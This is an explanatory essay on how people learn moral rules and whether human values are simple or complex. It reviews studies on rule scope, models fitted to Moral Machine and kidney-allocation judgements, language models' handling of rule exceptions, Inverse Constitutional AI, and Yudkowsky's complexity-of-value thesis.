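Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect rules to be about acts because most of the rules they have met were about acts. Nelson Goodman called this kind of expectation an *overhypothesis*. For example, someone might open several bags of marbles and find that each contains only one colour. If she then draws a red marble from a new bag, she can reasonably expect the rest to be red. That one marble is much more informative because she has already learned that the marbles in a bag tend to be the same colour.

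Ayars and Nichols tested this idea in three studies:

- Participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing it. Those in the second group were more likely to think that a further, new rule forbade allowing an outcome.
- Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to expect another than participants who had learned only one.
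- Participants read examples of laws that punish only deliberate acts or laws that also punish accidents. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

A simple calculation predicts the second result. A learner who doesn't know what share of rules forbid allowing an outcome might start by treating every share as equally likely. After she has seen $n$ rules, $k$ of which forbid allowing an outcome, the chance that the next one does too is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If all the rules she has seen do, that chance is two-thirds after one rule and four-fifths after three.

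However, the participants presumably started with some expectations. Suppose someone had already learned 100 rules, five of which forbade allowing an outcome. Learning three more of that kind would raise her estimate of the chance that a new rule does the same only from 5.9% to 8.6%, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment. The participants probably treated the experimenters' rules as separate from the rules they already knew. The studies show that people's expectations about rules respond to evidence, but an innate expectation could too, so they don't show how children first came to expect rules about acts. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the bias might be learned.

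Partington and colleagues looked at a different kind of scope, namely which people a rule applies to. Their example is the Mbuti, who thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages. One explanation is that humans have an innate tribal bias. Another is based on the size principle. If a child only sees members of one group breaking a rule, the child has reason to infer that the rule applies only to that group.

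In one study, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups violate a new rule. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds inferred the rule's scope from the statistics of the examples, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to both groups whatever they had seen. This makes it harder to explain all moral learning by the size principle, because nativists' evidence often concerns even younger children. Contrary to a tribal bias, both adults and children also favoured inclusive rules more than an unbiased statistical learner would have.

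Nativists can also reply that the size principle only compares rules already on the learner's list, so a child who uses it must already have the right rule on that list and concepts such as intention and cause. They can add that showing children *could* learn a rule statistically doesn't show that they do, and that the toy rule is much simpler than the rules people end up with. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that people arrive at fine distinctions that parents seldom explain, about the duty to rescue and about unreasonable risks.

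May points out that wide rules, which cover omissions as well as actions, are also common. People wrong each other by leaving debts unpaid and forgetting birthdays, and a theory of moral learning has to explain how we come to condemn those omissions. The size principle allows for this, since a single scolding for an omission eliminates the narrower rule, but the learner still needs that example.

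### Learning without new examples

People can also widen a rule by asking what it is for. *Learning social rules* compares this with closing a loophole in a law. If the nursery's rule is meant to stop people from tripping, a child can work out that leaving a toy on the stairs is as bad as putting it there, without seeing anyone scolded for it. Similarly, it is hard to think of a purpose for the right to vote that would apply to men and not to women. The post questions whether most rules that distinguish acts from omissions would survive if people asked what they were for.

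A rule's purpose can also be simpler than the rule. "Prevent falls" covers toys, spilled water and loose carpets, which might otherwise each need their own rule. But a purpose can usually be described in more than one way, and the learner has to choose between the descriptions. If the teacher mainly cared about tidiness, a toy left on a chair would matter too, even though nobody is likely to trip over it.

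People can also learn from the consequences of their choices. *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* describes four experiments in which 2,328 participants faced realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before making the next, and they adapted their decisions over 13 choices. So people who started with the same rules could come to rely on them to different degrees because their choices had turned out differently, even if nobody told them which choices were right.

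### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model mathematically how people learn to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A child can't learn this separately for every pair of people she might meet, so in their model she learns how much weight people give to six principles. These concern oneself, one's relatives, one's group, everybody, people with whom one has a reciprocal relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community.

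If $R_j$ is the welfare of person $j$, person $i$ chooses as if to maximise

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)R_i + \gamma_i\sum_{j \ne i}\alpha_{ij}R_j,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is one minus the weight she gives to herself. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much she values $j$. To find it, we add up her weights for the principles that apply to $j$, plus any special attachment she has to him.

Suppose Mia gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to her village and 0.1 to everybody, and has no special attachments. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30. Her loss counts for $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, and the other person's gain counts for $0.6 \times \alpha \times 30$.

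| Who would benefit | Principles that apply | $\alpha$ | Score for helping | Does Mia help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | Relatives, village, everybody | 0.6 | 6.8 | Yes |
| A neighbour | Village, everybody | 0.3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| A foreigner | Everybody | 0.1 | −2.2 | No |

A learner who only saw Mia help her brother couldn't tell whether she cared about relatives, villagers or everyone. Her refusal to help the foreigner shows that her concern for people in general has limits. Once the learner has estimated how much weight Mia gives each group, the learner can also predict how she will treat a cousin the learner has never met.

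The learner learns even faster by assuming that the weights of a group's members cluster around a group average. He estimates the average and the individual weights together, so watching Mia's neighbours also teaches him about Mia. This is a *hierarchical* model, and the group average works like an overhypothesis.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. The learner had to estimate six weights per person, or 120 numbers in total, rather than the 380 needed to estimate separately how much each person valued each of the others. It saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, all different and mostly made by relatives and members of its own group. It quickly inferred those people's values but remained very uncertain about the other group's.

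Like people, the simulated learner could go from scattered decisions to judgements about strangers. But the simulation didn't involve any real children, and its 500 decisions averaged 25 per person, which is more than "few examples" means for young children. The learner also started with the six principles and with information about who was related to whom and how much welfare was at stake in every decision. It was also given the rule by which people turned their weights into choices, so it didn't face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring values and rationality together.

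The basic model also cannot represent a rule against using someone as a means. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that they could add penalties for forbidden acts, but the learner would then have to find out which acts are forbidden.

They also distinguish learning other people's values from adopting them. In their model, children move towards the values of people they care about, and adjust their principles when these conflict with their feelings for a particular person. For example, Huckleberry Finn's friendship with Jim, an escaped slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. The simulations started with a society that favoured relatives and its own group. When a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, the society gave most weight to impartial principles after three generations. This took around ten generations when people instead formed attachments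 mainly to those they already met often. Values hardly changed when people didn't adjust their principles to fit their feelings.

May thinks something similar happened to American attitudes towards gay people. These attitudes changed across many age groups, so children learning new rules from their parents can explain only a small part of the change. A larger factor was probably that people discovered someone they already loved was gay, and then found their old views inconsistent. On this account, they revised their values without anyone giving them a new set of judged cases.

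### The complexity that the examples lack

Five yes-or-no verdicts can come out in only 32 ways, so a learner who relies on the verdicts on five given cases can reach at most 32 conclusions. If people can reliably learn one of the 3.5 billion "all of these" rules over twenty features from five verdicts, they must have ruled out almost all the others beforehand. A learner can get more information from examples that a teacher picks because they break the rule, since her choice is also evidence, but the learner must then assume correctly how she picks them.

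A learner's *prior* is what she assumes before seeing the examples. A strong prior can contain complexity that the examples lack, so learning a rule quickly doesn't show that the rule is short. "Don't hurt people on purpose", like "maximise happiness", is short only for a learner who already has the concepts it uses.

Nativists and their critics disagree mainly about where the prior comes from. If evolution supplied it, people everywhere may agree about a case because they share a grammar, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Kürthy says explicitly that researchers can study moral cognition without taking a position on what people ought to do.

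If people learned much of their prior, as Nichols thinks, moral judgement is more flexible. He also argues that common moral distinctions come from rational inference, which would counter the charge that they are just emotional reflexes. But as May observes, the evidence for these inferences is mostly what parents and society treat as violations, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A Mbuti child who inferred that stealing from villagers was fine could have reasoned well from the examples she had and been right about her community's rule, whether or not such stealing is actually wrong.

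Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the choice of prior as a trade-off, which they think also applies to machines that learn values from people. A learner with too little built-in structure will learn slowly and generalise badly, and one with too much may be unable to represent the values people have. A machine without a child's concepts and expectations could therefore need far more examples than a child to learn the same rule.

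## What models fitted to human moral judgements have found

A machine can learn from far more cases than any child will meet. Researchers have fitted models to several collections of human moral judgements, the largest of which contains about forty million. The results show how well a rule of a given length can reproduce these judgements. They should be compared with the best any rule could do, which is limited by disagreement among people. If 80% of people call an act wrong and 20% call it permissible, a rule that gives one verdict on that act can match at most 80% of their answers.

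### Forty million choices about cars

The forty million judgements come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, such as girls, old men, female doctors, criminals and dogs, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

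*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are female, old or doctors. In the model, each respondent gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The model assumes that respondents choose with Boltzmann rationality, so if swerving scores one point more than staying, they have a 73% chance of making the car swerve.

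Kim and colleagues wanted to learn a person's weights from eight of her answers and predict the other five. Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so, as in Kleiman-Weiner's model of moral learning, they assumed that each person's weights cluster around a group average. Their model also estimates which weights are correlated. Someone who cares a lot about saving infants probably also cares about saving pregnant women, so her answers about infants are evidence of how she weighs pregnant women.

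In samples of 4 to 128 people, the model predicted each person's remaining answers better as the sample grew. A version that treated each respondent separately didn't improve with more people, because it couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. Giving everyone the same weights also made the predictions worse. This suggests that people use rules of the same short form but weight them differently.

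The model also predicted which dilemmas people would find hard. American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. This suggests that the model captures something about how people decide, though a quite different rule could identify the same dilemmas as close.

Kim and colleagues chose the 18 features themselves, so they could have left out something important. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for what a simple model misses. They used 15.2 million of the Moral Machine's judgements, all about pedestrians, and started with a model that had 22 weights, the same for everybody. Twenty weights gave the value of each type of character, and the other two were penalties for swerving and for saving people who were crossing illegally.

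They then trained a neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same data. The network could combine the facts of a dilemma in any way that helped it predict the answers, so where it disagreed most with the simple model, the simple model was probably missing something.

Looking for dilemmas where the simple model disagrees with people's actual answers can be misleading. In the dilemma with the largest disagreement, 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Such a large difference is very unlikely to arise by chance among 649 independent people, so a recording fault or repeated answers from one person seems more likely. The network, which had learned from the similar dilemmas, predicted 17%.

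The simple model's predictions differed most from the network's when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The simple model added up its two penalties and often predicted that most people would choose to kill the human, but most chose to kill the animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a term for saving humans rather than animals. They found a similar problem with young and old people. Human versus animal and young versus old were two of six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers also added the other four: male and female, fat and fit, high and low status, and larger and smaller groups.

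In the second round, the researchers added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people. In the third and fourth, they added combinations of conditions, such as humans crossing illegally in front of the car with animals on the other side. The table shows how well each model predicted answers the researchers had held back.

| Model | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
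| Twenty character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

The additions closed the whole gap of 1.2 percentage points. A finer measure uses pairs of answers, one that saved the left-hand group and one that didn't. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the first answer a higher chance of saving that group. The 22 weights scored 81.4%, the final model 83.0% and the network 83.3%, so the additions closed about five-sixths of the gap on this measure.

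But the gap was small to begin with. Tossing a coin would predict half the answers correctly. The network improves on that by 26.8 points, and the 22 weights alone improve on it by 25.6. At eight bits each, the weights take up 176 bits, which is less than half the length of the rule about lives and promises in English. The network's numbers would take up at least 24,000. (A complete program would also need instructions for adding up the scores, and someone would have to tell it which characters are doctors or criminals.)

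The last row of the table gives roughly the best accuracy any rule could reach without information about who was answering. That figure is probably a little too high, because the lookup used the same answers it was predicting. The lookup still misses nearly a fifth of the answers because people disagree about the same dilemma. A model could predict those only by learning about individuals, as Kim and colleagues' model does.

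Agrawal and colleagues found that, in a choice between an old woman and a girl who was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save the girl's side when the same adult was added to both sides. A weighted sum would predict no change, because the added adult cancels out. People apparently excused a child who crossed on her own but blamed an adult who should have known better. In a new experiment, three of the four differences this explanation predicted were statistically significant.

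Other patterns look more like prejudice. The model's predictions improved when its preference for humans over animals excluded criminals. In another new experiment, people who had to choose between a human and a dog saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other humans. When there was no crossing signal, they also treated men and fat people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt.

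A philosopher might accept the excuse for children and reject the penalty for being fat. The model's accuracy gives her no basis for that distinction, since both terms help predict what people choose. The dilemmas also don't involve promises, lies or consent. Their designers built them from a short list of contrasts, which is partly why such a list fits them well.

### When people allow a rule to be broken

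Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, used queue-jumping to study how people decide whether a familiar rule applies. They gave people 25 reasons for going to the front of a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and analysed the answers of 301 participants. For example, one customer has dropped his spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich.

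The rule "never jump the queue" predicts that everyone will condemn queue-jumping in all 25 cases. A slightly longer rule lets people, such as the man who needs a spoon, go to the front if they don't want what the others are queuing for. This rule also failed, because it doesn't allow an exception for the diabetic, who wants to buy food. Awad and colleagues point out that either rule would make the verdicts all-or-nothing, but the share of people who approved varied by degrees from case to case.

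That doesn't show that any one person's rule is complicated. Suppose a third of people accept a delay of up to ten seconds, another third accept up to one minute, and the rest accept up to five minutes. Everyone will approve of a five-second delay, two-thirds will approve of thirty seconds, and one-third will approve of three minutes. Approval falls by degrees as the delay gets longer, even though each person follows a one-line rule.

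Awad and colleagues also asked participants how each act would affect the person jumping the queue and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Answers to the last question correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The benefit to the queue-jumper seemed to make no difference. People may therefore be using a principle like "Do it only if everyone in your position could do it without making things worse".

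This principle is short, but applying it requires imagining a deli where every diabetic goes to the front and working out how well it would run. Participants worked that out themselves and gave the researchers their ratings. But they may have decided on a verdict first and then rated the consequences to match. Awad and colleagues asked half the participants for their verdicts first and half for their ratings first, and the order made no significant difference to the verdicts in any of the 25 cases. We'd expect this if people consider the consequences whenever they judge, but it doesn't rule out that they fitted their ratings to their verdicts.

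Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested language models on 148 cases like these. The cases involved rules against jumping queues, damaging other people's property, and doing cannonballs into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers made up the last rule, so nobody could have learned its exceptions beforehand.

People's judgements about whether a child may break a camp's rule against cannonballs depend partly on the rule's purpose. In some cases the rule protects children's paintings from splashes, and in others it protects the art class from noise. When the rule was about splashes, only 32% of people would let a very small girl jump if she made a big splash but no noise. People also allow exceptions that have nothing to do with the rule's purpose. When the rule was about noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

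In 58 of the 148 cases, most people judged the act acceptable. A program that always answers "no" therefore gets 90 right, and the models of the time did hardly any better. The counts below are approximate because they come from percentages that Jin and colleagues averaged over four wordings of the question.

| Program | Cases right, out of 148 | Acts it correctly allowed, out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
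| Always says "no" | 90 | 0 |
| Delphi | 91 | 2 |
| Delphi++ | 92 | 15 |
| InstructGPT | 95 | 6 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 98 | 24 |

For the last row, Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. The model then allowed exceptions much more often, but it also allowed about 17 acts that most people forbade.

InstructGPT had the most trouble judging whether an act went against the purpose of a rule. It was right 40% of the time, barely more often than random guessing. It was better at judging how much harm an act would do. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the case. Its verdicts on queues for the bathroom also depended heavily on wording, and similarly worded cases tended to get similar answers.

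All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. They do show that a learner can have a great many verdicts and still miss the exceptions. Delphi's developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements about a wide range of everyday situations. According to Jin and colleagues, models trained this way typically score about 70 to 85% on new cases from the same collections. But Delphi scored 61% on the 148 cases, an example of the limitation of PAC learning that worried Aaronson.

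### Whose verdicts a model learns

One objection to Delphi is that a model trained on many people's verdicts can at best learn their average. This might be harmless if people disagreed only because some made random mistakes, but it matters more if they follow different principles.

Suppose three people judge the same acts. The first thinks an act is wrong exactly when it hurts someone, the second when it breaks a promise, and the third when it is unfair. A model trained on their majority verdicts will learn that an act is wrong when it has at least two of these three features. That rule could predict every majority verdict, yet none of the three people holds it. It would permit an act that hurt someone but was fair and broke no promise, which the first person thinks is wrong. The rule would also look more complicated than any of the principles behind the verdicts.

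The same could be true of the Moral Machine's 22 weights, because Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set to everybody. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving each person their own weights. But their approach would still misdescribe people who don't weigh features at all, and it needs several answers from each person.

It also treats a person's values as fixed. Researchers including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Vincent Conitzer and Jana Schaich Borg have tested this assumption by asking people the same questions repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six questions appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the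 repeats harder to notice.

In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years for a kidney, compared with five for A, and was expected to work 30 hours a week after the transplant, compared with ten for A. B was also overweight. About 63% of the choices favoured A. On average, participants gave their less frequent answer 14% of the time. Given how much this rate varied between participants, two answers from the same person would differ roughly one time in five.

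For three easier pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their less usual answer at most 1% of the time. The reversals on the harder pairs were probably not misclicks, because after each choice a window showed participants which patient would get the kidney and let them go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. These reversals have no single obvious cause, unlike the order effects in the surveys of philosophers, though the shuffled features may have produced some of them.

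A weighted model explains why the hard pairs are less stable. Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.3 for each dependant, 0.15 for each year of waiting and 0.02 for each weekly hour of work, and she ignores obesity. A's advantage over B is then

$$0.1(5) + 0.3(1) - 0.15(2) - 0.02(20) = 0.1,$$

so she leans slightly towards A. If her weight for work rises to 0.03, the total becomes −0.1 and she leans towards B. In one of the easy pairs, A would gain 15 more years than B, had two more dependants, had waited two years longer and would work ten hours less. The same change only lowers A's advantage there from 2.2 to 2.1.

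So we can't tell from one reversal on a hard pair whether her values have shifted a little, or whether they haven't changed and she is more or less guessing between options she rates about equally.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate these possibilities with a larger study of 404 people, who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants gave their less usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers also fitted a separate weighted model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often one person's models gave the same answer for new pairs.

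The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, so some people's decisions seem to have drifted. Independent random slips would have made sessions a week apart agree as often as sessions a day apart. Prediction error rates were also 5 to 16% higher for participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable participants.

Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got bored with comparing eight features 60 times a session. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. The choices alone don't show which kind occurred, so the learner needs a normative assumption to decide whether the earlier answers, the later ones or neither express the person's values.

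Asking people to explain their decisions helps, but can change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about similar kidney decisions. Two participants changed their opinion about whether dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others wanted more information before giving a firm answer, and a few had no clear strategy or seemed to use different ones for different pairs.

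One participant treated working hours as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. A weighted model would predict her choices well by giving working hours a positive weight, but it would be wrong to conclude that she values productive people more. That mistake could also lead to wrong predictions, because she might ignore working hours if the profiles included a direct measure of quality of life.

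### Turning preferences into written principles

Researchers chose in advance what each weight in these models represents. With language models, they can instead derive the principles from the data, in ordinary English. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did this for preferences between two chatbot answers. These preferences are only partly moral, since people also care whether an answer is clear or correct, but the method would work the same way for moral verdicts.

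Some AI developers train models with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging answers. Findeis and colleagues do the reverse and infer a constitution from existing preferences. A language model generates principles that could explain individual preferences, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the program keeps the ones, usually five, that predict the most preferences. To test the list, they give it to a language model and measure how many of the original preferences the model reproduces.

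The first test used 30 preferences made up from three rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. With the extracted lists, the model reproduced 87% of these preferences on average, and individual runs ranged from 73% to 97%. Without a list, the same model reproduced 38%. The lists often came close to the three rules, but the method didn't recover the rules reliably, even though they were short and the data contained no mistakes.

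Real human preferences were harder to capture in a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on another 65. The language model GPT-4o matched 68% of people's preferences when it followed a list of five principles and 73% without one. The model had already learned a good deal about what people like.

To test whether the lists contained any information, they reversed every preference, so that the data favoured whichever answer people had rejected. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed preferences on its own and 66% with a list extracted from them, so the lists did contain some information. But they weren't the best short description of the data, because the one-line rule of reversing GPT-4o's usual answers would have matched 72%.

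When GPT-3.5-Turbo used lists that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed data, it matched only 39%. GPT-4o did much better with principles of the same length. As with "maximise happiness", how well a short list works may depend mostly on who reads it.

A written list can still help when there are few examples. Findeis and colleagues also trained a conventional network on the same 65 reversed comparisons, and it matched 38% of the new preferences, far fewer than GPT-4o did with a list. The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in the Moral Machine data, where Agrawal and colleagues' network did worse than the simple models on small samples and better only when it had enough data.

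The method also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so it would miss a rare exception such as the one for a million deaths.

Some principles predict people's preferences even though hardly anybody would defend them. In two large collections of preferences, "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly all the preferences and matched 57 to 58% of those it applied to. Annotators may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long, or been impressed by length without noticing, but they probably weren't trying to reward long-windedness.

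Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different lists of principles can reproduce the same data equally well, so a successful list doesn't show which principles the annotators used. Even repeated runs on the same data can produce conflicting lists. In three of six runs on the original preferences, the list included a principle that favoured wordy or redundant answers, while one list favoured concise answers.

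## Whether the complexity lies in the values or in access to them

Findeis and colleagues' lists of principles were short, but they worked well only for a language model that already contained a great deal of information about what people like. The complexity missing from the lists may belong to the values themselves, in which case no short program could specify them. Or the values may be simple, and the complexity may come from the habits, mistakes and gaps in the evidence that make them hard to infer.

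### The complexity-of-value thesis

The best-known case for complex values comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*. He imagines programmers who must finish an AI system without letting it learn anything further from people. If the system is to act well, he argues, its goals will have to contain a large amount of data. Three claims together would imply this:

- What we want consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates.
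- Attempts to compress these facts into one elegant principle fail, as he thinks Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure did.
- Value is *fragile*, so a slightly wrong specification can lose nearly all of it. An AI with only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

The first two claims are almost the same in terms of description length, since a short program that generated the facts would also compress them. The third claim is separate.

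Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, yet they could later work out how the planets move because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence, apply to every factual question. He thinks values have no such common principles, so a learner that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth. But such a failure wouldn't show that he is right, because a learner that has only seen promises about books and dinners will also fail when a life is at stake, even if the true rule fits on a single line.

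### A list of goods

To make the thesis plausible, Yudkowsky uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that these don't reduce to each other. Freedom, for example, isn't valuable only because a little more of it often makes people happier. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have better options than giving people freedom, such as creating vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems terrible to us, we value more than happiness.

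W. D. Ross made a similar argument, which Heathwood describes. Ross compared two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure can't be the only good.

Comparisons like these count against particular short criteria, but not against all of them. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user pleasant and convincing illusions for the rest of her life. Some people think her life would be more pleasant than a normal one but worse. That judgement is a problem for the theory that only pleasure makes a life good. It is much less of a problem for another theory with only one basic good, which says that a good life consists in getting what you want, because most people want to do things and not just seem to do them.

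The number of goods on a list doesn't determine how many principles explain it. Frankena himself distinguished which things are good from what makes them good. Someone could accept a long list and hold that every item is on it for the same reason, for instance that each is a way of developing human capacities. A bare list seems to need such an explanation, because otherwise it is unclear why it has these items and no others. Pluralists can reply that monists also have to explain why their one good is the only one.

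Frankena's list is about 610 characters long, or just under 5,000 bits, which is far fewer than a million. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mostly on how much information it would take to define the items. He doubts that words like "happiness" have short definitions that separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones.

He illustrates this by imagining a teacher explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the teacher has to add something that didn't follow from the earlier answers.

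Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still convey the right intuition. The corrections may have something in common, which would weaken the example. "A conscious being is enjoying something that is really happening" would exclude all three suggestions, although "conscious" and "enjoying" may be no easier to program than "happiness". Surprise is also a poor measure of a criterion's length, since a pseudorandom function is short but its verdicts surprise everyone who lacks the key.

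### Most strings can't be compressed

Yudkowsky also argues more generally that reductions are likely to fail because most long strings have no short description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is below one in $10^{23}$, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, and each bit saved roughly halves the share.

The strings people encounter usually have an orderly source, so this argument is weaker than it would be if values were like a string picked at random. A table of the planets' positions on every night for a thousand years would fill a shelf of books. Nobody could tell by counting strings that a fairly short program can calculate that table from the laws of motion and some starting positions.

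If the 1,000 bytes are the shortest specification of worthwhile happiness, they can't be compressed by definition, but calling them the shortest assumes that no shorter one exists. If they are just the best specification anyone has written, whether they can be shortened is the question at issue.

The argument can't apply to the table of verdicts, because nobody could generalise from cases if a coin toss had settled every verdict. A criterion produced by a random 1,000-byte program would be less hopeless to learn, because its verdicts would still be related to each other. By the earlier bound, about 111,000 random cases would be enough to find a criterion that probably gave the right verdict in 95% of similar cases, if the learner had a feasible way to search for it.

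A defender of the thesis gave a more careful version of the argument in an online discussion with Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who has questioned it. The defender said that brains hold a great deal of information, and that expecting all of it to amount to a simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a grid. The defender concluded that the claim of simplicity is the one that needs positive evidence. Dai replied that much of what brains contain has nothing to do with values. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may swear at random, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others, but an account of what they value doesn't have to include these facts. The defender still has to argue that a substantial part of the brain's complexity is relevant to values.

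### Where motives came from

Evolution may supply that argument. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is a simple standard. But it gave people hunger, curiosity, affection and fear rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. These motives tended to increase the number of descendants their ancestors left, and they can persist when they no longer have that effect. Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that people who learn what sex evolved for don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

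This is good evidence that human motives are varied, but people disown some of them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* mentions our tendency to be most motivated when we have someone to fear and hate. That tendency may be as much a product of evolution as affection is, and the contributor thinks most people in the discussion would rather not have it.

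Dai suspects that reflection would remove a good deal more. He gets bored, for example, but sometimes wishes he got bored less easily, and he isn't sure he has any reason to turn boredom into something he values. When he asks why a future of endlessly repeated pleasure seems unattractive, he finds that he dislikes things that are too easy. He suspects this dislike comes from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his values on that.

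Another participant doubted that most people would agree to lose boredom, or sympathy for other conscious beings, however long they thought about it. Yet another argued that many values are self-preserving. Someone who wants varied experiences or wants to protect the people she loves will use those desires to judge any proposal to give them up, so the desires are likely to survive. A critic objected that beliefs can be self-preserving too, which is no reason to think them true.

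Dai's opponents also pointed out that someone who begins by protecting her values against simplification may reach a different reflective equilibrium from someone who begins by looking for values to discard. Dai agreed. He claimed only that the evolutionary argument gives no reason to call someone mistaken if her reflective values are simple, not that everyone's are.

### Why goodness might feel simple

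Yudkowsky suggests that people expect values to be simple because the brain uses a complicated process to work out how good something is but outputs a single quantity. The difference between good and bad happiness then seems as easy for anyone to see as the difference between red and blue, and a few examples seem enough to teach it.

If values are complex, Yudkowsky's suggestion that the brain reports a complex property as a single quantity explains why many people have missed this. The suggestion is not evidence that values are complex, because the brain could also report a simple property as a single quantity. We experience weight in much the same way as the beauty of a face, although only weight has a one-line formula. The suggestion weakens the feeling of simplicity as evidence that values are simple, but it doesn't affect the other arguments for and against complexity.

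A teacher who relies on the feeling may give too few examples. Yudkowsky warns that a set of labelled cases may include no case whose label depends on some parts of a 1,000-byte criterion. If the labels leave 50 bytes undetermined, $2^{400}$ specifications fit them equally well.

Soares describes how this could happen. Suppose a training set contains happy people, whom the teachers rate highly, and people in pointless misery, whom they rate low. The ratings also fit a rule that assigns high value to human-shaped objects that look happy, and a machine following that rule might fill the world with small animatronic dolls. The teachers probably never thought to include dolls. The machine could identify features that don't vary in its examples and ask about them, but there are too many such features. It could spend weeks asking about wind patterns and altitude before it asked whether the happy-looking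 objects must have brains.

In this example, the difficulty is in inferring the criterion from examples, not in the criterion's length. "Rate a world by how many conscious people are happy" is one line, but even if it were the whole truth about value, a learner whose examples never included the dolls would fail on them.

Fragility doesn't depend on length either. Suppose ten goods each score 1 and the value of a life is their sum. A specification that omits one of them loses at most a tenth of the value. If the value is their product instead, a life that scores zero on the omitted good is worth nothing. The two formulas are about equally long. Katja Grace has observed that the usual examples of fragility involve rather special changes, such as deleting boredom or consciousness altogether. Small errors spread over many weights might do much less harm.

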